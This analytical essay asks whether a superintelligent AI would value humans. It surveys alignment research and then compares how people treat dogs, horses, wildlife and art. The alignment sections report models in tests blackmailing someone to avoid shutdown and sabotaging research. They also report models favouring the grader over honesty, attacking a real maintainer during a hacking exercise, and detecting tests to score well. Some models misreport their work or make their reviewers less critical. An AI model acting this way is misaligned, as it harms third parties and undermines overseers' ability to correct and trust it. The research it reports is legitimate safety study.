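Developers make a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT in roughly three stages. In the first, they train the model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. To predict the next line of a loving mother's letter to her sick son, or of a kidnapper's ransom note, the model has to learn something about how the writer thinks. By the end of this stage it can imitate both kind and cruel characters, but nothing yet makes it prefer the kind ones.

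The developers then pick a character for the model, show it examples of an honest, considerate assistant, and adjust it until it responds the same way. The model might come to care about people's welfare wherever that is at stake, or it might learn something narrower, such as how a considerate assistant talks in a chat. If all the examples are chats, they fit both possibilities equally well.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, a grader (usually automated) scores the results, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Rewarding concern for people could strengthen that concern, but it could also strengthen a habit of working out what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing AI that was rewarded for collecting a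 coin but learned to run to the right instead. A model that had learned to seek high scores would look caring for as long as caring behaviour earned them.

### Training a model to behave well

Anthropic has tested its models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reading a company's email learns that a man who is about to shut the model down is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happened and what training would stop it.

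The researchers concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats and had not prepared the models to act on their own. The models therefore fell back on the text they were first trained on, which included plenty of science fiction in which AIs behave badly, and treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The model could play several characters, and a different name was enough to weaken the considerate one.

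The researchers then compared several kinds of extra training. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
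| Refusing, with ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right behaviour had little effect until the examples included reasons. The most effective training set for its size consisted of examples in which the model advises a person facing a dilemma. These examples looked least like the tests, yet training on them changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than its successors.

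Claude wrote each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude more closely. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to help people because it cares about them and about humanity as a whole. For now, the company also wants Claude to put human oversight of AI ahead of its other values, so that it would not resist correction even if it thought resisting was right. Williamson's humanoids, by contrast, put guarding people above obeying them.

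Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably. This cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories had not been written to target blackmail. The result gives some support to people who write open letters to future AIs, because it suggests that the text about AIs in a model's training data affects how the model acts. But the training used many millions of tokens of this material, far more than any letter contains.

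OpenAI got a less encouraging result from a similar experiment. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on extra documents about AIs that behaved well or badly. The bad examples made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason through problems. In more realistic chats and tasks, the kind of document made little difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to say when such training will work.

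Anthropic's improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but Kutasov and colleagues used exercises that rewarded harmless behaviour. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if other exercises rewarded cheating.

It is also unclear whether the training produced care. The tests measure whether a model refrains from doing something terrible, which it could do for several reasons. In one sample of reasoning, a model trained on the advice notes that exposing the affair could destroy Kyle's marriage, but most of its other reasons concern integrity, legitimate authority and whether people can trust AI. An AI that reasoned like this might leave people alone on principle, without any of the fondness an owner has for a dog. People would be safe as long as the principles held.

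Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, another sign that the models had not fully adopted the character. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose training used these methods.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He added that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Anthropic knew how to train a model not to blackmail Kyle, but it could not count on that training to work in situations nobody had thought to test.

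### When caring gets in the way of a task

A model can have some concern for people and still ignore it when something else matters more. Højmark and colleagues measured one motive that might outweigh such concern, the wish to satisfy a grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning and made two copies of each. One copy read invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other read documents with those preferences swapped. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

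If a model kept promises because it valued honesty, the two copies would behave alike. If it wanted to do as OpenAI's leaders wished, the copy that believed they preferred honesty would keep its promise more often. The late version of o3 did neither:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
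|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version looked very honest when it thought honesty would score well. Across 14 sets of coding tests, the model also sided with the grader more often as training went on, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asks for an odd number, but the model notices that a grader rewards even ones and disregards the user.

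The researchers planted these beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise a test if the prompt stated the grader's wishes. They used versions of o3 without safety training, so the experiment shows what reinforcement for results does by itself, and the public version of o3 may behave better. The experiment still complicates one of Christiano's reasons for optimism. He argued that training would not remove a slight kindness, because kindness would rarely affect an AI's performance. He may be right, but training could also add a stronger drive that overrides the kindness.

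If an AI were kind only because graders rewarded kindness, it would have no clear reason to stay kind after a takeover, when nobody would be left to grade it.

In an incident in July 2026, a model put a task ahead of real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit its use for hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating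 alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

During the exercise, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it might have made an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise.

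With about four additions, the model usually said correctly, when the researchers asked it separately, that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But with all 16 additions, it still went ahead in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in most runs but continued in three of 25.

So the model had, at least in this simple form, the moral knowledge that Prinzing hoped to give an AI, but it did not act on it. Järviniemi and colleagues think it engaged in motivated reasoning. It gave many bad arguments about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that let it carry on. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. The researchers suspect that the motive was a drive to complete tasks, although they had little information about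 how Anthropic had trained the model.

Depending on the model, between 43% and 89% of the runs in the study in which it went ahead contained no explicit reasoning about harm. This limits the comfort an optimist might take from the bad arguments in other runs, on the grounds that a mind that cared nothing for people would not need an excuse for harming them.

Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though the latter figure is hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it saw were fabricated. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5 and zero for the newer Opus 5.5. Opus 5 held back mainly because the attack would be harmful or against the rules, whereas Mythos 5 did so mostly because of practical obstacles. The newer Claude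 models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognizing the test.

These results come only from hacking exercises, in which the model's job is to break into systems and many of the people it encounters really are fictional, so they are weak evidence of how it would treat someone asking for medical advice. They are still a problem for the small-care argument, which assumes that even slight concern for people would win out when sparing them required little. Mythos 5 usually did not leave the maintainer alone, even though doing so would only have meant failing an exercise.

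### How models weigh human lives

Some researchers have tried to measure directly how much models value people. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by offering models a long series of choices between two outcomes, such as saving a number of people in one country or a number in another. They treated each outcome as having an average value μ to the model, with some random variation σ. The chance that the model picks outcome A over outcome B is then

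P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ turns the gap between the two values into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large gap gives nearly 100%. The choices of larger models fitted this pattern better, which Mazeika and colleagues took as evidence that models develop something like a system of values as they become more capable.

Some of the values that the 2025 paper "Utility Engineering" found in current models looked alarming. The paper calculated that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If a far more capable AI had such preferences and acted on them, it might choose to keep few Americans.

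But these exchange rates magnify small leanings. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the value of saving N people rises with the logarithm of N:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here a measures how much the model responds to numbers, and b is higher for nationalities it favours. If a is the same for two countries and their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is 0.46, a is 0.2 and the random variation (the square root in the first formula) is 1. Offered one Japanese life or one American life, the model picks the Japanese life about 68% of the time. That is a mild preference, but the exchange rate comes out as

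e^(0.46/0.2) ≈ 10

If the model responded twice as strongly to the number of people, the same preference between nationalities would give a rate of about three to one. A rate of ten to one may therefore reflect a strong preference between nationalities or a weak response to the number of people.

The models also had to choose between two outcomes, with no direct way to indicate that two lives were equally valuable. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that small changes in how researchers present questions can greatly change the preferences they find in models. They warned that a narrow set of experiments can give a misleading picture of a model's values.

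Even a stable answer would be weak evidence of how a model will act. Mythos 5 gave the right answer about harming the maintainer and went ahead anyway, so a model might equally give disturbing answers in a survey and never act on them.

### What good behaviour shows about motives

Most people who use today's models find them polite, patient and helpful. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't show the models are mostly good. In their view, an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily "95 percent nice", because niceness is not a single quantity that an AI can have more or less of. They argue that an AI could behave well for many reasons, most of which would not lead it to treat people well once it had far more power.

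A chatbot's helpfulness may be weak evidence that it cares about people, because it can do little except answer the user, and helping is usually the easiest way to get approval. Similarly, someone who eats every day at the only restaurant in a village may not like the food, and we would learn more by seeing where they ate after several others had opened. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI with drives resembling curiosity and a love of conservation might seem humane now and still treat people badly as a superintelligence. They argue that people will flourish only if flourishing people are part of the outcome the AI likes best among all those it can bring about.

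The experiment on o3 supports this argument better than the restaurant does. A model with the goals its developers intended and a model whose goal is high scores will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so more examples of good behaviour under those conditions cannot show which kind of model it is. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives another example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment because it recognised when it was being tested, so the score did not show that the problem had been solved.

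AIs also sometimes behave badly in ordinary work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that downplay problems and write reports claiming things they have not achieved. Some of these reports fooled AI reviewers, occasionally even reviewers told to look for that kind of cheating. AIs that appointed their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews less critical. This behaviour is much less dramatic than blackmail, but it is what one would expect if training had rewarded work that looked good.

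Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made one of the best cases for the other side in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They argue that human values can't be very complicated, because they run through almost everything people write and nearly everyone understands the basic ones. A model should therefore learn them early, before it knows enough about its own training to fake them. Developers can also adjust every part of a model directly to get the behaviour they want, whereas natural selection could shape behaviour only indirectly, through genes. This difference weakens the comparison with evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on when they expect an AI's version of love to come out wrong.

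An experiment from early 2025 unexpectedly supports this view. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, none of which mentioned people or morality. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. It seems to have learned to be a bad character in general, which suggests that its different kinds of good behaviour had been connected. Yudkowsky wrote that this was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that good things were getting tangled up together inside the model. Kutasov and colleagues saw good behaviour spread in a similar way, when lessons about giving advice stopped a model from committing blackmail.

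If good traits do occur together, an AI might learn a workable version of human kindness without anyone having to specify it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs acquire preferences just from the ideas they read about, and suspect that people do so because of peer pressure and a tribal past. But developers also train the model to play a kind character that it already knows from books, which is a more promising start than random goals would be.

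The package also seems easy to undo, since about 6,000 examples of faulty code were enough to do it. Belrose and Pope's argument is strongest for the first two stages of training. Developers have since greatly expanded the third stage, in which a model learns from results instead of human examples. The most troubling evidence in this section, from o3, comes from that stage.

Each side has trouble explaining some of what current models do. Models treat people much better after reading advice about other people's problems, which they would not do if they were indifferent to people. But a model also ignored 16 reminders that someone was real and continued what it was doing. A machine that cared about people as a good owner cares about a dog would not have needed so many reminders.

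### What would change each side's mind

Some experiments could give a reasonable sceptic more reason to think that AI systems care about people. Researchers could repeat the experiment on o3 with kindness in place of honesty, and make the model believe that graders reward cruelty or that nobody is grading. If the model stayed kind, and later versions stayed kinder than earlier ones, its kindness would not depend on reward. The evidence would also be stronger if models behaved well in tests they did not suspect were tests, under names other than Claude, and in long tasks where sparing someone meant failing.

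Some evidence from current models should already worry optimists. When Anthropic's researchers weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being in a test, the model misbehaved more in some tests. It would also be a bad sign if the gap between what models say about harm and what they do widened as they became more capable. The gap was largest in Mythos 5, but later Claude models attacked less, so there is no simple trend yet.

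Such evidence may become harder to collect. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to read a model's motives from its internal activity. Showing that the same concern for people guided a model in chats, hacking exercises and fictional dilemmas would be better evidence of care than any amount of good behaviour.

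Yudkowsky and Soares could still reply that they expect an AI's preferences to change as it becomes more intelligent and reflects on them. No current model has had the chance to take over the world and declined. Researchers can simulate that choice, but a model capable of taking over would probably notice the simulation.

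## How people treat the pets, wild species and artworks they value

People have controlled the fate of dogs, horses and paintings for centuries. How these have fared is evidence of how humans might fare under an AI that was fond of them in the same way.

### Dogs and wolves

Dogs descend from wolves that came to live with people, and they now far outnumber wolves. *The Effectiveness of Dog Population Management* puts the world's dog population at around 700 million. *Grey wolf*, an assessment of the species, puts the number of wolves at between 200,000 and 250,000, or about one for every 3,000 dogs. *The Weight of Responsibility* (Weizmann Institute of Science, 2023) calculates that domestic dogs weigh as much in total as all wild land mammals.

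Wolves were once the most widely distributed mammal in the world. People poisoned and persecuted them for killing livestock, which cut their range by about a third. They have recovered in some places since about 1970, partly because governments began to protect them. *Humanity's Best Friend*, a paper about dogs, notes that the wild ancestors of cattle, horses and dromedary camels died out, although their domestic descendants are widespread. The animals that people wiped out were often close relatives of the ones they kept, and differed mainly in living independently, which weakens the optimistic conclusion that being liked protects a species.

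About three-quarters of the world's 700 million dogs roam freely, some with owners and some without, and many live on whatever food people leave or give them. Wozniak's dog, which gets steak every night, is treated better than most.

### What owners give their dogs, and what they decide for them

A well-kept dog lives longer and more safely than a wolf. A newborn Jack Russell terrier in Britain can expect to live 12.7 years, according to *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs*, whereas few wild wolves reach ten. Europeans spend about €29 billion a year on pet food and €24.5 billion on other pet products and services, according to industry figures in *Developmental programming in dogs*. In England, the law also requires owners to meet their animals' needs, and courts can imprison people for up to five years for cruelty to animals.

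However, the owner makes nearly all the important decisions. In rich countries, the owner usually decides when the dog goes out, whether it may go off the lead, which other dogs it meets, and whether it has puppies. Surveys by the American pet industry have found that owners have about four in five pet dogs neutered. English law even lets an owner have a healthy dog put down, provided it is done humanely.

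The best defence of neutering is that it spares other animals. By most estimates, American shelters killed more than ten million dogs and cats a year in the early 1970s, many of them from unwanted litters. The number has since fallen sharply, and neutering is one of the main reasons. According to the ASPCA's *U.S. Animal Shelter Statistics*, 5.8 million dogs and cats entered American shelters and rescues in 2025. Owners had given up about 30% of them, and most of the others were strays. People adopted 4.2 million animals, and shelters killed about 597,000.

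The United States has roughly 90 million dogs and, by the more cautious of two estimates in *The relative benefits for environmental sustainability of vegan diets*, about 61 million cats. So the shelters killed about one animal for every 250 in the country. That annual risk is low and still falling, but the animals killed are seldom in shelters through any fault of their own. Large dogs now wait longer for a home than they did five years ago, which can leave shelters without room for new arrivals.

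### Flat-faced dogs

Some of the worst harm to dogs comes from breeding them to look appealing. Pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs have very short muzzles, round heads and large eyes, much like the babyish features Lorenz listed. Flat-faced breeds made up 17.6% of British dogs, according to *Dog breeds and conformations in the UK in 2019*, an analysis of more than two million dogs. More than half of the flat-faced dogs belonged to breeds with severely shortened faces. French bulldogs were the most common pedigree breed among dogs under a year old.

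A short-skulled dog still has much of the soft tissue of a normal dog, and this tissue can block its airway. Vets test for breathing trouble by listening to the dog's throat with a stethoscope before and after a three-minute run. Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*, used this test on 898 dogs of 14 breeds and compared the results with earlier ones for the three most popular flat-faced breeds. In the earlier results, only 7% of pugs, 10% of French bulldogs and 11% of bulldogs had no abnormal noise or difficulty breathing. Not all of the others were ill, because the mildest grade covers noises that vets can hear only with a stethoscope. Dogs in the worst grade cannot exercise properly or may turn blue.

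Along with a short muzzle, being overweight and having narrow nostrils raised the risk of breathing trouble, but the three factors together accounted for only 20% of the variation between dogs. King Charles spaniels had less trouble than their very flat faces would suggest. Breeders could therefore probably help these dogs a lot by choosing parents that breathe well, without giving up the breeds.

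In *'Teleonomes in Tatters'*, McGreevy, Mellor and colleagues (2026) argue that breeding has harmed dogs in ways that go beyond a list of diseases. Breeders have changed dogs' bodies much faster than what dogs want. A pug may still want to run, follow scents and play with other dogs, but it can't breathe well enough to do so comfortably. Better care cannot solve the problem, because the dog struggles even when resting in a comfortable home. Charles Darwin called the heads of bulldogs and pugs "monstrosities" in 1868, and people have since made them more extreme.

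McGreevy and colleagues cite a life expectancy of 4.5 years for French bulldogs, compared with 11.2 for British dogs in general. The French bulldog figure is probably too low, because researchers calculated it from the ages of dogs that had died, and the breed had become popular so recently that few had had time to grow old. In 2024 Kirsten McMillan and colleagues, who also included living dogs, estimated 9.8 years. McGreevy and colleagues also cite 8.6 years for extremely flat-faced dogs and 12.7 for others, which suggests that extremely flat-faced dogs live much shorter lives even if the French bulldog figure is wrong.

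The owners of these dogs care about them. They pay a lot for the puppies, take them to the vet and often see snoring as part of the breed's charm. The Netherlands has banned breeding dogs with the most extreme faces, as *BOAS in the Boston Terrier* notes, but elsewhere breeders mostly follow buyers' tastes. An AI that kept humans because it found one of their features endearing could exaggerate that feature in the same way. It might not notice that this made them worse off if it had come to regard their discomfort as normal.

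### Horses after the car

Dogs were never as useful to most people as horses were, so horses are a better test of what happens when people no longer need a valued animal for work. The table's figures up to 1960 come from Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007) and include mules. The later figures are industry estimates for horses alone, the last from the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study*.

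| Year | Horses in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1915 | 26.5 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million |
| 2003 | 9.2 million |
| 2023 | 6.65 million |

In *Horses*, the AI researcher Andy Jones uses this collapse as a warning to human workers. He points out that engines improved steadily for about two centuries, while horses lost their place suddenly. He writes that 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950, but in Kilby's figures the population fell by 60% over those years and by almost 90% between 1915 and 1960. The decline was fast by historical standards but lasted longer than most horses live, so much of it could have happened because people bred fewer foals.

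However, farmers sent some of their old horses to slaughter. In an official report, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, Csorba (1959) compared the yearly fall in numbers with the number of animals killed in inspected plants to make animal food. The number killed was equal to 6% of the fall in 1940 and 49% in 1956. Most of the meat went into food for dogs and cats, although Americans were fond of horses too.

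People kept the surviving horses for sport and pleasure, and some breeds grew while the total shrank. Breeders registered about 2,000 Thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024). Many of today's horses live well. Owners who belonged to horse associations spent about $10,000 per recreational horse on running costs in 2022. The US Department of Agriculture has found that old horses make up a growing share of the population and may be living longer.

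The number of horses now depends on what people can afford. Annual registrations of new foals in the main American breeds averaged about 280,000 in the early 2000s, fell after the 2008 financial crisis, and were about 124,000 in 2022. A horse that costs $10,000 a year is easy to give up when money is short. A superintelligence would rarely be so short of resources, except perhaps in a war with other AIs.

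People protect wild horses in the United States because they like them, but they also decide how many there should be. In 1971 Congress protected the wild horses and burros on federal land. The agency in charge decides how many the land can support, removes the surplus and offers those animals for adoption. In 2006, when the target for the range was 28,000, about 32,000 were living there and another 26,000 were in government holding facilities. On the Maryland side of Assateague Island, park staff gave mares contraceptive injections to hold the herd at 150 adults. Managers have a sensible reason to limit the western herds, which could otherwise double every five years and strip the land they graze.

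Soares can point to the collapse in these figures, while an optimist can point to the recovery, which came once enough people had the time and money to ride. The disagreement is about whether such a result would be acceptable for humans. If the world's population fell and recovered in the same proportions, it would drop to about a billion and then rise to about two billion. Some people might find that reasonable if it came about through fewer births and everyone alive was well looked after. Others would regard the loss of billions of future lives as a disaster, and nobody would accept people being slaughtered as horses were.

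### Wild species

A superintelligence might value humans as people value wildlife, and leave them in something like a nature reserve. But people have not protected wildlife very well, even though they care about it. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. People and their animals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while a 2023 estimate for wild mammals on land and at sea was about 60 million.

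Conservationists also spend much of their money on animals that people find attractive. *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (University of Hong Kong, 2025) examined nearly 15,000 projects to conserve particular species over 25 years. It found that almost 94% of threatened species had received nothing, while nearly a third of the money had gone to species that were not threatened. More than a thousand lizard and snake species are at risk, but 87% of reptile funding went to the seven species of marine turtle.

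The European Union's main conservation fund shows the same preference. In *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030*, researchers counted about €970 million for Europe's 1,800 vertebrate species and €150 million for its 130,300 known invertebrate species. That is about €539,000 per vertebrate species and €1,150 per invertebrate species, a ratio of 468 to one. Charities' need for donations partly explains this preference. They publicise the animals that donors like, which brings in more donations for those animals and pays for more publicity. *Popular interest in vertebrates does not reflect extinction risk* calls this cycle a "flywheel".

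A species that nobody admires can go extinct almost unnoticed. In 1864 zoologists described the Java stingaree, a small, plain ray from shallow Indonesian waters, and then hardly studied it. According to *Too threatened to try*, it was the first marine fish documented to have gone extinct because of human activity.

People are less careless than these figures suggest. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* found that 58.7% of threatened species in the best-studied groups of animals benefit from at least one conservation measure. This is consistent with the 94%, because a frog without its own project may still live in a national park set up for tigers. People also rescue some of their favourites. The giant panda, for example, was recovering well enough by 2016 for the International Union for Conservation of Nature to stop listing it as endangered.

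Even the ten animals that the public finds most charismatic, which include tigers, elephants and gorillas, are mostly threatened with extinction. *The paradoxical extinction of the most charismatic animals* suggests that people fail to notice because they constantly see these animals in films, adverts and toy shops. A superintelligence would know how many humans were left. But tigers are threatened more by people who want their land or skins than by people who are mistaken about their numbers, and a few such people can endanger a species that millions admire.

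### Editing what one preserves

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a sincere conservationist would be a dangerous guardian. In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that people want to preserve nature only as far as it fits their other values. People campaign for pandas, for example, but ignore the giant earwig. Yudkowsky and Soares set aside cases where people sacrifice nature for something else, since better technology might make those sacrifices unnecessary.

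The screwworm fly lays its eggs on living animals, and the larvae eat their flesh. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether people with unlimited technology would preserve this unchanged. People might prefer larvae that anaesthetised their victims, or a fly that laid its eggs in plants. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might find some human states of mind just as abhorrent. It could keep a version of humanity without loneliness, or without music, and regard this as an improvement. Soares made a similar point in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. If people tuned nature to suit their own tastes, he wrote, the equivalent for humans would be a "fascimile of humanity", which he does not count as survival.

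One of their examples, the gastric-brooding frog, is poor. They say it died out because it was unappealing, but it fascinated biologists because the mother raised her young in her stomach. Scientists described the first of its two species in 1973, and both had disappeared by the mid-1980s, more than a decade before anyone identified the fungal disease that probably killed them. The frog was lost mainly because people didn't know enough to save it, and a superintelligence is less likely to have that problem.

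The argument has more support than it was originally given, because people have already used imperfect technology to remove or change species. In the second half of the twentieth century, the United States drove the screwworm out of the country by releasing huge numbers of sterilised males, and hardly anyone objected. To fight malaria, researchers are now developing mosquitoes whose altered genes would spread through a wild population and shrink it. People have also changed dogs almost beyond recognition through selective breeding alone.

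Many conservationists, by contrast, value wildness, which means leaving animals to live and die in their own way. Rangers in national parks usually let wolves eat deer. An AI with this attitude would not alter people. But rangers who respect wildness also leave injured deer untreated, so such an AI might stand by during an epidemic or a war it could easily stop. Many people would accept that in exchange for being left alone, but it would not be the comfortable life that Wozniak expected.

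### Works of art

Museums look after their paintings more carefully than most people look after their animals, but they keep most of their collections off display. The British Museum displays about 80,000 objects, or 1% of the eight million or more it owns. The Louvre shows around 35,000 of its nearly half a million works, or about 7%. Curators have good reasons for this, since light fades drawings and scholars may need thousands of broken pots that few visitors would want to see.

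Museums do not always keep stored objects safe, even those they value in principle. ICCROM, an intergovernmental organisation for conserving cultural property, has estimated that about 60% of the objects in museum stores worldwide are at risk from poor conditions. In 2023 the British Museum admitted that around 2,000 items from its collection were missing, stolen or damaged. Many were small gems that nobody had properly catalogued, and a museum can fail to notice the loss of such items even after owning them for two centuries.

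Owners have also altered masterpieces to suit themselves. When officials moved Rembrandt's *The Night Watch* to Amsterdam's town hall in 1715, they cut strips off all four sides to fit it between two doors. In the late 1930s, workmen at the British Museum scraped the Parthenon sculptures with metal tools to make them whiter, because the donor paying for their new gallery liked them that way. Greek artists had painted the sculptures in bright colours. Conservators today try to make only changes that a successor could undo, which shows that keepers can learn restraint.

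Museums also get rid of works they own. Some years ago, the Indianapolis Museum of Art graded its 54,000 objects from A to D, and about a fifth got a D, which made them candidates for sale or transfer. American museums commonly use the money from such sales to buy works they prefer. A person, unlike a painting, would lose a great deal by spending 50 years in a dark storeroom or being moved to another city, so the comparison with art is reassuring only if an AI would not treat humans like the works in storage.

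Loving art also creates no duty to the people who make it. In 1897 a British force captured Benin City, in what is now Nigeria, deposed its king and carried off thousands of bronze and ivory objects. The quality of the bronzes astonished European scholars, and museums have kept them in excellent condition ever since. For most of the following century, this admiration did nothing for the kingdom whose craftsmen had made them. In 2022 Germany agreed to hand over ownership of more than a thousand of the objects because Nigerians had demanded them back for decades and had persuaded people that returning them was fair. A superintelligence might admire human work just as sincerely, but humans would have much less chance of shaming it into treating them well.

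### What more resources would change

People can blame some of this record on a lack of money, space or knowledge. Shelters kill healthy dogs because they run out of room, and the Java stingaree died out partly because hardly anyone was studying it. A superintelligence would be less limited in these ways, so an optimist can fairly expect it to do better. People's treatment of animals has also improved, which strengthens the optimist's case. American shelters kill far fewer animals than they did 50 years ago, and wolves are returning to places where people once paid for their skins.

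Greater resources do much less to prevent harm that comes from the keeper's tastes. French bulldogs became fashionable in rich countries with excellent vets, and horse managers with ten times the budget would still have to choose a herd size. The record therefore supports only part of what the analogy needs. Kinds of animal that people value often survive, sometimes in enormous numbers, but people choose those numbers and may change the animals' bodies. An individual animal's prospects depend mostly on its keeper. Dogs as a species are in no danger, yet American shelters killed about 320,000 of them in 2025.

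## Whether an AI that valued humans would keep living people or replace them

Americans love dogs, but their shelters kill healthy ones because hardly anyone is attached to those particular animals. An AI might value humans in the same general way and see no reason to keep the ones now alive. Yudkowsky and Soares make this replacement objection most fully in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. They say people often conclude that an AI will keep humans because it will have some taste in beautiful or interesting things and humans make such things. Their main examples are Musk and Schmidhuber.

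### An AI that loves symmetry

"Truth" and "beauty" sound so agreeable that people tend to expect good results from an AI that values them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore try the reasoning on symmetry, which stirs fewer hopes. The left side of a human body roughly mirrors the right, and humans make a lot of car wheels. Someone could argue that an AI with a love of symmetry would want to protect them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in stages, granting the optimist more each time:

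1. The atoms in a human body could form something far more symmetrical, and the AI could build factories that turned out symmetrical objects more efficiently than human civilisation does.
2. Suppose the AI has such an odd idea of symmetry that humans rank near the top. The people now alive would still not be the most symmetrical humans possible, so the AI could keep cloning the most symmetrical person or engineer better ones.
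3. Suppose the AI does breed humans. It could keep more of them by storing them cheaply than by letting them walk about, so they would probably end up in something like farms.

Hens show what the farms might be like. Nobody has found a more efficient way to make eggs, so hens are protected from replacement in a way that humans would not be under the symmetry-loving AI. This has made hens numerous, but farmers who mainly wanted eggs kept them in miserable conditions because that was the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Farmers also bred hens that laid faster, and chickens that grew so much breast meat that some cannot walk.

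Some people have pressed farms to treat hens better, but only because they care about hens as well as eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would likewise keep people alive and well only if it cared at least a little about them directly, and not just about something they have or produce.

They think the argument applies just as strongly to truth and beauty. An AI that wanted truth would need some measure of it, and humans would fall far short of the maximum on any measure. Even if the AI liked the kinds of truths that humans tend to express, rather than random sums, it could produce human-style conversations with fewer resources by doing so without humans. The same objection applies to the expectation that an AI would find people interesting, as Patel pointed out to Musk.

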